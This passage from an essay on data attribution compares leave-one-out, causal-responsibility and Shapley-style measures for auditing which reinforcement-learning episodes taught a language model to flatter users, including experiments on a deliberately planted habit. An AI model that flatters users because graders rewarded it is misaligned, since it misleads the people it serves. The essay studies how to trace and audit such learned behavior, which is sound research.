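The tests all used supervised training, however. MAGIC would probably carry over to replay, where the logged episodes are a fixed dataset, if the training algorithm responds smoothly to small changes in the weights. PPO's clipping could interfere with this. Recollection looks much harder. Even with all the random numbers fixed, a tiny change to the model can change one word in a rollout, and everything after that word may then be different. A derivative doesn't capture such jumps. These are inferences, since Ilyas and Engstrom don't discuss reinforcement learning.

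### From each episode to all of them

It is hard to fault the strict view as long as it only claims that no single episode made a difference. It doesn't follow that the episodes made no difference. Suppose that either of two episodes is enough to teach a habit, and write B(S) for the probability of the behavior after training on the set S:

B({1, 2}) − B({2}) = 1 − 1 = 0

B({1, 2}) − B({1}) = 1 − 1 = 0

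B({1, 2}) − B({ }) = 1 − 0 = 1

Both leave-one-out scores are zero, yet removing both episodes eliminates the habit. Each score measures the effect of removing one episode while the other remains, so neither measures the effect of removing both.

K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, gave a similar example to show that leave-one-out is not a gold standard. At the time, researchers commonly judged faster attribution methods by how well they matched leave-one-out scores. In the example, a classifier's training data include two green triangles. Removing one triangle hardly moves the classifier's boundary, but removing both changes it completely. K and Søgaard concluded that it is misleading to call the triangles uninfluential.

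They also argued that leave-one-out scores are unstable. They trained small image classifiers on about 1,000 handwritten digits or 800 handwritten letters, scored every training example for its effect on each of 200 test images, and repeated this with different starting parameters. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.04 for the digits and 0.004 for the letters. Averaging over 20 models raised it to 0.13 for the digits and left it near zero for the letters, although an ordinary correlation, which gives more weight to extreme scores, reached 0.60 for the digits.

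The instability argument has weakened somewhat since 2021. It compares scores across different runs, but a single-model score concerns only one run. *MAGIC* shows that the effects of small deletions within a run can be highly predictable. We would also expect low correlations between runs if most true effects were tiny. Instability still matters to a company that plans to retrain with new random choices, because it can't rely on the old scores. Better estimation doesn't help with the triangles, though, because even a perfect method would give each of them a score near zero.

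As an alternative test, K and Søgaard proposed planting mislabeled examples that contain a trigger and checking whether an attribution method gives them high influence. They planted 100 such images among the digits. Removing any one of them would probably change little, since the other 99 taught the model the same association. A method therefore scores well on this test by recognizing members of an influential group, which defenders of leave-one-out never claimed leave-one-out could do.

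The defender can reply that people misread the score. A triangle's score correctly measures what would happen if only that triangle were missing. To find the effect of losing both triangles, one has to remove both.

This seems right, but it weakens the view considerably. The score now depends on the rest of the training run as well as the episode. The same flattering rollout could score high in a run with few others like it and near zero in a run with thousands, so a score near zero doesn't show that the rollout was harmless or that the grader was right to reward it. And to learn whether the episodes mattered together, the auditor has to choose which ones to remove. Leave-one-out was attractive partly because it avoided that choice, but it does so only when the question is about one episode.

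Hammoudeh and Lowd distinguish between necessary and sufficient training examples. Most influence methods look for necessary examples, without which the model would get worse even if it kept all the others. Coreset research instead looks for a small set of examples that is sufficient to train a model about as good as the original. In the three-line example, each episode is sufficient and neither is necessary, so a search for necessary episodes finds neither.

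Lewis left room for a version of the strict view that avoids the invalid step. He thought it unclear whether, in symmetrical cases like the two fires, each candidate is a cause or neither is. If neither is, we can still say that the combination is a cause. A defender could likewise hold that no single episode caused the flattery but that the episodes together did. This is consistent, but leave-one-out can't identify which episodes belong to the combination, because the arithmetic exercises also score about zero.

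### When the zero is only an estimate

The zeros so far have been the true effects that actual retraining would give. In practice an auditor will almost always have only estimates, and an estimate can be zero when the true effect is not.

This can happen even when the influence function is exact. Suppose a candidate wins by 51 votes to 50. If we reduce the weight of one supporter's vote from 1 to 0.99, the candidate still wins, so the derivative, and therefore the influence function, is zero. Yet the vote decided the election, because deleting it would produce a tie. Ilyas and Engstrom rule out such cases by requiring training to be smooth, but many standard training routines don't meet this requirement without modification.

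Most influence-function methods for neural networks add further errors. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, the standard formula assumes that the loss is convex (roughly, that it has a single valley) and that training has reached the bottom. Neural networks generally don't meet these conditions, and Ilyas and Engstrom point out that the approximations then lose their guarantees of correctness. The two approximations they tested were so far off in scale that they had to rescale the predictions to plot them. K and Søgaard used the exact formula on their small networks and found that the scores changed a lot with small changes in the damping factor, a constant added to make the formula computable. A near-zero score from such a method is therefore weak evidence that retraining would change nothing.

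Estimates can also be positive when the true influence is zero. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe a method called Downsampling, which trains many models on random subsets, typically 70% of the data, and compares the models trained on an example with those trained without it. If the candidate who needs 51 votes gets 70 out of 100, no single vote makes a difference. But if we repeatedly draw 70 of the 100 ballots and still require 51 votes to win, the smaller samples remove the surplus that made each vote dispensable. The candidate now gets about 49 votes on average, the result is often close, and including a particular supporter's ballot raises the chance of winning by about 0.045.

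## The view that every contributing episode is a cause

Several definitions of causation rest on the same idea as Downsampling. Under these definitions, a factor was a cause if the outcome depends on it in some smaller or altered version of the situation. By that standard, all 70 people who voted for the winner helped cause the win, and thousands of episodes may have helped cause a model's flattery.

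Applying these definitions to training episodes is an inference throughout, and it often means pretending that episodes are interchangeable.

### The NESS test

NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Hart and Honoré first described the test, and Wright worked it out in much more detail from 1985 on. Wright never gave it a mathematical form, but Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reconstructs it roughly like this. To find out whether event A caused outcome B:

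1. Choose a set S of events that actually occurred, with A among them.
2. Check that S is sufficient for B.
3. Take A out of S and check that the remaining events are not sufficient for B.

If some choice of S passes both checks, A is a cause of B.

In the two-fires case, let S contain only the first fire. That fire was enough to burn the house down, and removing it leaves S empty, so it is a cause. The same reasoning applies to the second fire. This gives courts a reason to hold both people responsible, which the but-for test doesn't. In the pollution example, let S contain any five of the seven polluters. Five are enough to cause the harm and four are not, so each of the five is a cause. Every polluter belongs to some group of five, so all seven are causes.

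Likewise, if 3,000 of the 5,000 flattery-rewarding episodes are just enough, any 3,000 of them form a set that is sufficient only with all its members. Each of the 5,000 belongs to such a set, so each is a cause. An arithmetic exercise that never affected flattery isn't a necessary member of any such set, so the NESS test distinguishes it from the flattery-rewarding episodes, which the auditor's list of zeros couldn't do.

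### The Halpern–Pearl definitions

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl start from a causal model, which is a list of variables with an equation for each one. For flattery, let Eᵢ be 1 if the model learned from episode i and 0 if it didn't, and let F be 1 if the trained model flatters most users. If any T episodes are enough, the equation for F is

F = 1 if E₁ + E₂ + … + E_N ≥ T, and F = 0 otherwise

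To ask what would have happened without an episode, we set its variable to 0 and solve the equations again.

In words, X caused an outcome if we can hold some other factors at chosen values and find that the outcome then depends on X. The but-for test is the special case where we hold nothing. To put this in symbols, write [Y ← y] φ for "φ would be true if we set Y to y". In the version that Halpern and Pearl published in 2005, X = x is a cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

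1. X = x and φ are both true in the actual situation.
2. We can split the variables into a group Z, which includes X, and a group W, and find values x′ and w such that
   - (a) [X ← x′, W ← w] not-φ
   - (b) [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z\*] φ, for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of the rest of Z, where z\* stands for the actual values.
3. X contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

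Part (a) is the but-for test in altered circumstances. Part (b) requires that the outcome still occur in those circumstances as long as X keeps its actual value, so that the alterations don't prevent the outcome by themselves. The third condition stops "dropping a match and sneezing" from counting as the cause of a forest fire.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, apply an earlier version to a candidate who wins an election 11–0. No voter passes the but-for test. But if five voters had chosen the opponent, the candidate would have won 6–5, and each of the six remaining supporters would have cast a deciding vote. Any of the eleven voters could be among those six, so all eleven are causes of the win.

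That earlier version, from 2001, did not require part (b) to hold for every subset of W, and it admitted some odd causes. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives an example from Hopkins and Pearl in which one person loads a gun that nobody fires, while somebody else loads and fires another gun and kills a prisoner. The 2001 definition makes loading the unfired gun a cause of the death, because the death would depend on it if the first gun had been fired and the second hadn't. The 2005 definition rules this out. If we undo only the fatal shot and leave the first gun unfired, the prisoner lives, so part (b) fails. If a training algorithm discards a rollout that earned a high reward, that rollout is like the unfired gun and shouldn't count as a cause either.

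### Causes and parts of causes

In the 2015 paper, Halpern changed the definition again. We may now hold other factors only at the values they actually had. Writing w\* for those values, the second condition shrinks to

[X ← x′, W ← w\*] not-φ

This changes the result for the 11–0 vote. All eleven people voted for the winner, so we can no longer make one voter decisive by imagining that five others voted differently. The candidate loses only if six voters switch, so any six voters together are a cause, and a single voter is only part of one. If there are 5,000 episodes and 3,000 would have been enough, any set of 2,001 episodes is a cause.

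Halpern sees an advantage in this. If a forest fire needed both a lightning strike and a dropped match, the modified definition counts each as a cause, but if either alone was enough, it counts each as only part of a cause. The earlier definitions call them causes in both situations. He also observes that what we ordinarily call a cause often corresponds to part of a cause in his sense. For simple votes, the change therefore seems to be mostly one of terminology.

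In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Beckers (2021) returns to the NESS idea and tries to define "sufficient" precisely. Beckers combines six definitions of sufficiency with two of necessity and proves that one of the results is equivalent to Halpern's modified definition. The 2001 and 2005 definitions match none of the results. Those two definitions allow us to set other factors to values that never occurred, whereas the NESS test uses only events that occurred.

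But Beckers prefers a different member of the family. The modified definition corresponds to a weak kind of sufficiency, in which a set of events only has to produce the outcome when everything else takes its usual course. Beckers requires the set to guarantee the outcome, through intermediate steps if necessary, whatever values the variables outside the set and those steps take. In the 11–0 vote, any six supporters guarantee the win however the other five vote, but five supporters alone do not. Each voter is therefore a full cause, as in the original NESS test.

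The two accounts really disagree when one factor controls the others. Beckers discusses a case by Rosenberg and Glymour in which a gang leader orders his obedient gang to join him in shooting someone. They all fire at once, and any one of the shots would have killed the victim. Without the leader nobody would have fired, so he is a but-for cause. Under Halpern's modified definition he is the only cause, and the other shooters aren't part of a cause. Rosenberg and Glymour find this morally intolerable. Under Beckers's definition, everyone who fired is a cause.

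Beckers also complains that Halpern's verdicts change for no good reason. In another version of the two-gun example, both guns are fired and either shot would have killed the prisoner. If the shooters decide independently, the person who loaded the first gun counts as a cause, or part of one, under all the definitions. If the first shooter fires only because the second does, the loader no longer counts under the 2005 and modified definitions. If the second fires only because the first does, the loader counts again under both. Under Beckers's definition, the loader counts in all three cases.

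One drawback of this view is that the definition can count a factor as a cause even when no setting of the other factors would make the outcome depend on it, as an example from Beckers shows. Readers who think a cause must make a difference under at least one setting will find this hard to accept. Much of the argument on both sides also consists of matching verdicts to intuitions about examples, and people's intuitions differ.

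For training runs I would still lean toward Beckers.

Later episodes resemble gang members to the extent that earlier episodes made them happen. If one early batch were a but-for cause, the modified definition could exclude thousands of later flattering episodes as causes, even though the model also learned to flatter from them.

### The degree of responsibility

A yes-or-no verdict treats a voter in an 11–0 win the same as a voter in a 6–5 win. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a factor's degree of responsibility as

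degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes that make the outcome depend on the factor. The degree is 0 if the factor isn't a cause. In the 6–5 vote no other changes are necessary, so each winning voter has a degree of 1. In the 11–0 vote five others must switch, which gives 1/6. In a 1001–0 vote 500 must switch, which gives 1/501.

With N interchangeable episodes when T suffice, an episode becomes decisive once exactly T are left, including the episode itself. That takes N − T removals, so

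degree of responsibility = 1/(N − T + 1)

If the outcome in the sigmoid example is that p is at least 0.5, each episode's degree is about 1/1,083, because the run has 2,164 episodes and p reaches 0.5 after 1,082 average updates.

| Example | N | T | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–5 vote | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Seven polluters, five units needed | 7 | 5 | 1/3 |
| 11–0 vote | 11 | 6 | 1/6 |
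| 70 votes, 51 needed | 70 | 51 | 1/20 |
| 1001–0 vote | 1,001 | 501 | 1/501 |
| Sigmoid run, p at least 0.5 | 2,164 | 1,082 | 1/1,083 |
| 5,000 flattery episodes, 3,000 needed | 5,000 | 3,000 | 1/2,001 |

The useful part of the degree of responsibility for an auditor is its denominator, which is the smallest number of episodes whose joint removal would prevent the outcome. Chockler and Halpern suggest a similar use in engineering. If every component has a low degree of responsibility for whether the system works, the system can survive several failures at once.

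These degrees are not shares of the credit. Eleven voters' degrees of 1/6 add up to 11/6, whereas the Shapley value would give each voter 1/11. They also don't measure the size of an effect, since removing one average update from the full sigmoid run lowers p by only 0.00001.

These degrees also depend heavily on the threshold that defines the outcome. If the outcome is "p at least 0.9", 1,215 episodes suffice and each episode's degree rises to 1/950. If it is "p at least 0.99", reaching it takes all 2,164 episodes and each one has a degree of 1. If an auditor sets the threshold at exactly the value p had reached when training stopped, every episode becomes a but-for cause.

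Halpern calls 1/(k + 1) "admittedly a naive definition" and mentions alternatives. One is 1/2ᵏ, which falls much faster. For the sigmoid run, it would have more than 300 zeros after the decimal point. Another considers how many different ways there are to make the factor decisive. Halpern cites experiments in which people seem to assign responsibility by something like the number of changes needed, and later work suggesting that they also consider the number of ways.

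### Episodes that came too late

Suzy's rock shattered the bottle and Billy's arrived too late, but a model with variables only for the two throws represents both in the same way. Halpern and Pearl add a variable for whether each rock hits the bottle. Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's rock hasn't already hit. Under the modified definition, we can hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit. The bottle then stays whole if Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because no facts we could hold fixed would make the shattering depend on it.

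The NESS test has more trouble here. In an example of Wright's, Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison works. The poisoning and the drinking look like a sufficient set, which would make Claire's act a cause of the death. Wright replies that the set must also include the condition that Pamela was alive when the poison took effect, and she wasn't. Halpern objects that the poisoning and the drinking are already sufficient for her death, because either the poison kills her or she is dead before it takes effect.

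The threshold equation for episodes ignores order, which is also a weakness of the two-throw model. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, describes a computer system that must eventually grant every request. In one run, three grants follow a single request. No single grant is necessary, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1/3. To say that only the first grant mattered, we have to add variables for the order of the grants.

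For a training run, the extra variables could describe how much the model learned from each batch. The model did not learn to flatter from the customer-service tasks, which came after the essay-feedback episodes. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the essay episodes, the model doesn't flatter, so the essay batch is the cause and the customer-service batch was a backup.

Dyrkolbotn argues that we should treat a possible cause as preempted only if independent evidence supports doing so. Training logs can provide this evidence if they record the size of each update. Like Billy's throw, some late episodes contribute nothing, either because their advantage is zero or because clipping reduced their update to zero.

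Most episodes after saturation still have a small effect, though. In the sigmoid example without a baseline, a flattering answer at p = 0.99 raises θ by 0.001, compared with 0.099 at p = 0.01. Such an episode is more like a polluter who discharges a hundredth of a unit than like a rock that misses. Whether an episode contributed also depends on which outcome we are explaining. An episode from the second half of the run can't have caused p to reach 0.5 for the first time, because that had already happened, but it can have contributed slightly to the rate of flattery in the finished model.

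### Whether an early success has a special claim

An early flattering answer makes later ones more likely, but in the sigmoid example the later ones do not depend on it the way the gang's shooting depends on the leader's order. Without its first success, the learner would have kept trying and flattered again about 100 episodes later, whereas the gang would never have fired without the order. An early success is more like the leader's order if the behavior was so rare that training would probably not have produced it a second time.

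The early success has a much larger effect than a late one under recollection, but the degree of responsibility doesn't reflect this well. The figure of 1/1,083 assumes that every episode delivers the average update. Suppose instead that we remove actual successes, starting with the earliest, and let the altered learner generate new episodes after each removal. The learner flatters once in 100 attempts, so we only have to remove about 11 successes to hold p at 0.01 for the first 1,082 episodes. The remaining 1,082 episodes then bring p to about 0.5. Removing these 11 successes has the same effect as removing 1,082 average updates, so the degree of responsibility of an early success is about 1/11.

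But a late success gets nearly the same score. Once about 11 early successes are removed, the outcome is so close that removing a late one can change it, provided the model, now learning more slowly, would still have flattered in that episode. The score depends on how many successes must be removed before one more removal would change the outcome, and those removals can be the same whichever episode is being scored.

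The degree of responsibility changes again under replay. The log contains about 1,082 flattering answers, and about 56 of them are enough to bring p to 0.5, so each has a degree of about 1/1,030. Any report of an episode's degree of responsibility therefore has to specify both the continuation and the threshold.

### Too many causes

An auditor who asks what made the model flatter people may not find a list of 5,000 episodes useful. Calculating each episode's degree of responsibility doesn't shorten the list if every episode has the same degree, 1/2,001.

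Some versions of the view also count factors as causes even when they seem to have worked against the outcome. Halpern reports an example by Livengood in which candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. Under the 2005 definition, A's 17 voters are causes of the win and B's two voters aren't. But if there is a third candidate, C, who gets no votes, B's voters become causes of A's win. If eight of A's supporters had voted for C, the count would have been 9–2–8, and if one of B's supporters had then switched to C as well, A and C would have tied. By the same reasoning, if a model had three competing habits, an episode that rewarded bluntness could count as a cause of its flattery.

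The modified definition and Beckers's both avoid this result. The long list seems to me the right answer to the question of which episodes contributed, and it still leaves out the arithmetic exercises.

 It just doesn't tell the auditor which of them to look at first.

### Knowing which sets are sufficient

We can't apply the NESS test until we know which sets of events are sufficient, and Halpern thinks Wright leaves this undefined. The poisoned tea was sufficient for Pamela's death only if she wasn't immune to the poison and nobody gave her an antidote in time. It is hard to see where the list of conditions should stop. If a patient dies after taking a new drug, we may not even know whether the drug can kill.

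In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) offers a partial remedy by using causal models to give a definition in the spirit of the NESS test. He also gives conditions under which it agrees with the Halpern–Pearl definition, and these conditions hold in all the examples he and Pearl had considered. The model's equations determine which conditions are sufficient for an outcome, but applying the definition still requires knowing those equations.

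For a training run, that means finding T. Episodes aren't interchangeable, and training involves randomness. Otherwise, an auditor could retrain without half of the episodes, check whether the model still flatters, and narrow down T in about a dozen runs. If the outcome is "the habit appears on at least 50% of the prompts", the same training setup was enough to produce it in two of Nautiyal's three runs but not in the third.

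An auditor who is unsure how many episodes were necessary can average the degree of responsibility over the possibilities. Suppose the auditor thinks that 5,000 episodes were present and that either 3,000 or 4,999 were necessary, with equal probability. The degree of responsibility is 1/2,001 in the first case and 1/2 in the second, so its expected value is about 1/4. Chockler and Halpern call this kind of average the degree of blame, because they mainly use it to describe what a person could have foreseen before acting. The average may not be very informative, since 1/4 is far from both possible values in this example.

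When episodes differ, there is no single T, and the auditor has to consider subsets of episodes. Chockler reports that computing exact degrees of responsibility is intractable for all but very small systems. In hardware and software checking, engineers make the computation manageable by looking only for causes above some chosen degree. That shortcut wouldn't help much with a heavily redundant disposition, where every episode could fall below the cutoff.

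### Choosing the variables

The verdicts also depend on what counts as a separate factor in the model. In another of Wright's examples, one defendant discharges 15 units of effluent and another discharges 13, when 14 units are enough to cause an injury. If the first defendant could only discharge everything or nothing, the second defendant's 13 units are not a cause under the 2005 definition, because the 15 units are enough without them and 13 units alone are too few. But if the first defendant could have discharged 4 units, the 13 units are a cause, because the injury would have depended on them in that case.

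An auditor's choice of variables can also change what counts as a cause. Suppose that 3,500 flattery episodes came from essay feedback and 1,500 from customer service, and that any 3,000 of them are enough to produce the disposition. If the auditor treats the two environments as the variables, only essay feedback is a cause. If the auditor treats each of the 5,000 episodes as a variable, every customer-service episode is a cause too, with the same degree of responsibility as each essay-feedback episode.

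Halpern considers this dependence an advantage, because it turns a vague argument about causes into one about which model better describes the situation. In the effluent case, he suggests choosing the values according to the options the first defendant actually had. A company that can only keep or drop whole environments would then use environments as its variables, and one that can filter individual episodes would use episodes.

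Dyrkolbotn finds this kind of dependence strange. If Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a full one, Jane isn't a cause of his death under the NESS test or Halpern's modified definition. But if Julie's only alternative was to give him half a dose, Jane is a cause. Jane did the same thing in both cases, and Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why her status should depend on Julie's options. He would say that Jane contributed either way, even if she gave only 1% of a dose. By that standard, the customer-service episodes contributed to the flattery whether or not the company could remove them one at a time.

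## The view that credit should be shared among the episodes

If thousands of episodes helped make a model a flatterer, we can try to divide the effect among them. Suppose training raised the rate of flattery by 98 percentage points. On this view, each episode gets a share of the 98 points, and the shares, unlike degrees of responsibility, add up to the total.

The usual method for sharing credit is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in game theory in 1953 to divide what players earn together. Researchers in data valuation later applied it to training examples. Extending it to episodes causes some problems.

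### The Shapley value

Imagine that we add the episodes to training one at a time, in a random order, and write down how much each one raises the probability of flattery when it joins. The Shapley value of an episode is its average contribution over all possible orders. With B(S) for the probability of the behavior after training on the set S, and n episodes in total, this comes to

φᵢ = (1/n) · Σ [B(S ∪ {i}) − B(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

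The sum runs over all sets S that leave out episode i, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S. So the formula averages over the sets of each size, then averages those results across all sizes from 0 to n − 1. Leave-one-out influence uses only the largest set, which contains all the other episodes.

Zheng, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley*, list the four axioms behind the formula:

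- Efficiency: the values add up to B(all episodes) − B(no episodes).
- Symmetry: two episodes that make the same difference to every set get the same value.
- Nullity: an episode that makes no difference to any set gets zero.
- Linearity: if the outcome is a weighted sum of two outcomes, each episode's value is the same weighted sum of its two values.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four.

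An auditor would care most about the efficiency axiom, which makes the Shapley values add up to everything training added to the disposition, whereas the leave-one-out scores leave nearly all of the flattery unexplained. The values are also in the same units as the disposition, so the auditor can add them up by grader or by week of training and report, for example, that 60 of the 98 points belong to essay feedback. Treating whole environments as the players, instead of single episodes, can give a different split, so the auditor has to choose the unit first. Linearity also helps, because it lets the auditor compute values for each prompt and average them.

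If the arithmetic exercises make no difference at all to flattery, nullity gives them a value of zero, which separates them from the flattering episodes. If they slightly change a shared parameter, they get a small value, possibly a negative one. An episode that rewarded bluntness would normally get a negative value, and the positive values would then add up to more than 98 points.

But these axioms began as conditions for dividing money fairly, and it isn't obvious that causal credit has to obey them. In the case of the two fires, symmetry and efficiency give each fire half the credit for burning down the house, although either one was enough to burn down all of it. A defender can answer that the half is only a bookkeeping convention and doesn't measure how much damage one fire could have done. That seems fair, but then the shares can't be read as forecasts either.

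### Interchangeable examples

*When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (Bai and Zhi, 2026) analyzes training data that contain many examples of the same kind. In its simplest model, the examples fall into separate kinds, called modes. One example teaches the learner everything about its mode, and each mode the learner never sees adds ρ to the learner's error. Suppose a mode has m examples, with m at least 2.

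1. Remove one example. The other m − 1 still teach the kind, so nothing is lost and the leave-one-out value is 0. This holds for every example in the data.
2. Add the examples in random order. Only the first of its kind to arrive makes a difference, and the difference is ρ.
3. Each of the m examples is equally likely to arrive first, so each has a Shapley value of ρ/m.

The leave-one-out values of the episodes of the kind add up to 0, while their Shapley values add up to ρ, the value of the whole kind.

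A single episode almost never teaches a disposition by itself, so the assumption that one example is enough doesn't fit reinforcement learning. But the division by m doesn't depend on that assumption. If the episodes of one kind are interchangeable, and their effect on the disposition doesn't depend on the other kinds, then symmetry and efficiency imply that each episode's value is the kind's worth divided by m, whether it takes one episode of that kind or 3,000 to produce the effect.

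Bai and Zhi criticize such scores. They show that selecting training data by keeping the highest-valued examples tends to pick the same kind repeatedly. In a synthetic test with ten classes and room for ten examples, the ten with the highest Shapley values covered 6.0 classes on average, while a method that took its earlier picks into account covered 9.7. The classifier trained on the first selection was right 61.5% of the time, compared with 89.5% for the second and 60.1% for a random selection. An auditor who reads only the ten highest-scoring episodes could likewise see one variety of flattery ten times.

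### Four measures of one vote

Besides the Shapley value, game theorists use the Banzhaf value, which averages a player's contribution over all sets of the other players, weighting each set equally. The two values differ clearly for the 11–0 vote, where six votes are enough. A voter's Banzhaf value is the probability of casting the deciding vote if each of the other ten voters tossed a coin. This requires the ten to split five to five, which happens in 252 of the 1,024 possible results.

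| Measure | Each voter | All eleven voters |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/6 | 11/6 |
| Shapley value | 1/11 | 1 |
| Banzhaf value | 252/1024, about 0.25 | about 2.7 |

Three of the four average the same contributions with different weights. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) describes them by how much weight they give to sets of each size. The Shapley value weights all sizes equally. The Banzhaf weights form a bell shape around sets that contain half of the other players, because most sets are about that size. Leave-one-out puts all its weight on the largest set, where one more episode matters least if redundancy is heavy.

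This also makes the Banzhaf value unpredictable for training runs. In the example where any 3,000 of the 5,000 flattery episodes are enough, a random half contains about 2,500 episodes and practically never as many as 2,999. Adding one more therefore almost never brings the total to 3,000, and each episode's Banzhaf value has more than 40 zeros after the decimal point. In the sigmoid example, however, a random half of the 2,164 episodes leaves the learner near p = 0.5, where one update changes p most. Each episode's Banzhaf value is then about 0.005, and the values add up to more than ten times the amount training added to p.

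The Shapley value is much easier to find. If all 2,164 episodes deliver average updates, they are interchangeable, and each gets 0.98/2,164, or about 0.00045. That is some 46 times the leave-one-out effect of 0.00001. We can calculate this share from the total and the number of episodes, without any training runs, so it gives the auditor no new information. Shapley values become informative when episodes differ, but then they take a lot of computation to find.

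The figure of 0.00045 doesn't reliably predict the effect of deleting episodes. A quarter of the episodes hold a quarter of the credit, about 0.245, but removing a random quarter under recollection lowered the final probability by only 0.011. For half of the episodes, the credit and the actual drop are both 0.49, but only because the example is symmetrical around its midpoint.

### Credit along the run

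Shapley values ask about sets of episodes that nobody trained on. Another way of sharing credit stays with the run that took place and asks how much each update moved the model toward the disposition at the time. The usual score is

credit of episode i = step size × (gradient of the behavior) · (direction of episode i's update)

One way to score an episode's contribution is to take the dot product of its parameter update and the gradient of the behavior's probability. This product is large when the update pushed the parameters in a direction that made the behavior more common. TracIn, a score of this type, adds up the products over all the training steps that used an example.

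*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) connects such scores to the Shapley value. It treats each training step as a game in which the players are the examples in that step's batch and the payoff is the change in the model's validation loss, starting from the parameters the run had actually reached. Because steps are small, the payoff is close to a sum of separate contributions, and each example's Shapley value within the step is close to the product above. Adding these values over all steps gives In-Run Data Shapley. It satisfies efficiency for the run as a whole, since the values add up to the total change in loss.

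In the sigmoid example, an average episode at probability p gets a credit of η[p(1 − p)]². This is 0.00625 at p = 0.5 and about 0.00001 at either end of the run. The credits add up to 0.98, as the Shapley values do, but 82% of the total goes to the 266 episodes that took p from 0.10 to 0.90. Leave-one-out gives every average episode 0.00001 and the Shapley value gives every one 0.00045, whereas credit along the run varies by a factor of more than 600.

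The first 949 episodes get 9% of the credit. That seems too little, since without them the learner would never have reached the stretch where it learned fastest. Credit along the run includes only the immediate effect of each update, not the later learning it made possible.

This division of credit also depends on the scale on which we measure the behavior. Hu and colleagues, whose method applies TracIn to PPO, use the logarithm of an action's probability as one of their targets. On this scale, going from 0.01 to 0.10 counts for more than going from 0.10 to 0.90, because the first is a tenfold increase and the second is ninefold. For the same sigmoid run, the first 949 episodes now get 50% of the credit and the last 949 get 2%. The Shapley values of average episodes stay equal on either scale.

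Hu and colleagues deliberately score records only within one round of training. A score that spanned several rounds but ignored how each update affects later data could have errors that grow exponentially, and they can't simply differentiate through the data collection because it involves random sampling. Their scores therefore measure only which records in a batch pushed the model toward the behavior in that round, which is narrower than what the auditor wants to know.

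In a driving simulation, the researchers tracked which records did most to teach a car to slow down behind another vehicle. At first, these were records in which slowing down had turned out better than expected, or another action had turned out worse, regardless of the traffic. Later, the top records came from situations that resembled following a vehicle. Once learning had nearly converged, most records' scores settled near zero and were mostly noise, as we would expect once a behavior saturates.

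Wang and colleagues saw a related shift when they trained the small language model GPT-2 on a mixture of texts and scored the texts for their effect on a mathematical passage. General web pages helped in the first few steps, then hurt, and ended with a value near zero.

### How well the scores find the right rollouts

People mostly use these scores to discard bad data. Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, score each episode in PPO training by whether its update points in the same direction as an update on human-preferred reasoning. They drop the episodes with negative scores and weight the rest in proportion to their scores. One of their models got 46.1% of a set of grade-school math problems exactly right with this method, compared with 40.3% under ordinary PPO. They also note that episodes about reasoning the model has already mastered provide a negligible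 learning signal, which is another example of saturation.

This kind of success doesn't show that the scores divide credit correctly. Filtering works if the scores have the right sign more often than not and their errors average out over thousands of episodes. An auditor who wants to name the episodes behind a disposition needs the individual scores to be accurate.

Nautiyal tested that directly, with discouraging results. The planted habit came from a bonus that certain rollouts earned early in training, so Nautiyal knew which rollouts had caused it. The training algorithm was GRPO (group-relative policy optimization), which generates several answers to each prompt and scores them against one another. Gradient-based scores ranked the boosted rollouts at the top 4 to 5 times as often as chance would have. But ranking the training steps by gradient size, without any information about the habit,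 did about as well, at 4.2 to 4.5 times chance.

The reason is that GRPO produces no gradient from a prompt whose answers all earn the same reward, and if the rewards differ, it rescales the differences to a standard size. A large gradient therefore mainly indicates that many prompts had answers with differing rewards, and the bonus made rewards differ. The scores identified the steps in which the model learned something, but among those steps they were hardly better than chance at picking out the boosted rollouts. They could not have done much better, because all the rollouts in a step shared one gradient.

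Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each rollout, using fresh answers from saved models that already showed the habit most of the time. The probability a model assigned to its own wording predicted the habit at least as well as any gradient score did. After Nautiyal corrected for this probability, the direction of the gradient ranked an answer with the habit above one without it in 49%, 62% and 63% of comparisons for the three training runs, where 50% is chance. With a new set of answers from the second model, the 62% fell to 53%.

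However, the gradient for the nonsense word alone, rather than for the whole answer, pointed toward the habit in all three runs. This is encouraging for habits that consist of a particular word, like the goblins, but flattery is usually spread over an entire answer. The model also had only 1.5 billion parameters, and a short round of supervised training had introduced the habit before reinforcement learning began.

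Liu and colleagues found evidence of a systematic error too. Scores from a single round tended to overrate records from late in an episode, compared with estimates that follow an update through later rounds. So in a long task, an auditor might credit the final steps with too much of what the model learned.

### What copies do to the shares

The best-known objection to the Shapley value is that someone can increase their share by submitting the same data twice. Han and colleagues study this for games with diminishing returns, in which a player adds less to a larger group. They assume that a copy adds nothing to a group that already contains the original or another copy. Under these conditions, they prove that the total Shapley value of a player and its copies rises with every copy, toward what the player could achieve alone. The total Banzhaf value stays the same with the first copy and then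 falls toward zero. The leave-one-out total is zero once there is one copy.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the flattery rate is 0 without training, 0.6 after training on essay feedback alone, 0.5 after training on customer service alone, and 0.8 after training on both. Suppose the company then includes the essay data several times.

| Essay data included | Essay total, Shapley | Essay total, Banzhaf | Essay total, leave-one-out |
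|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Twice | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Ten times | 0.57 | 0.009 | 0 |
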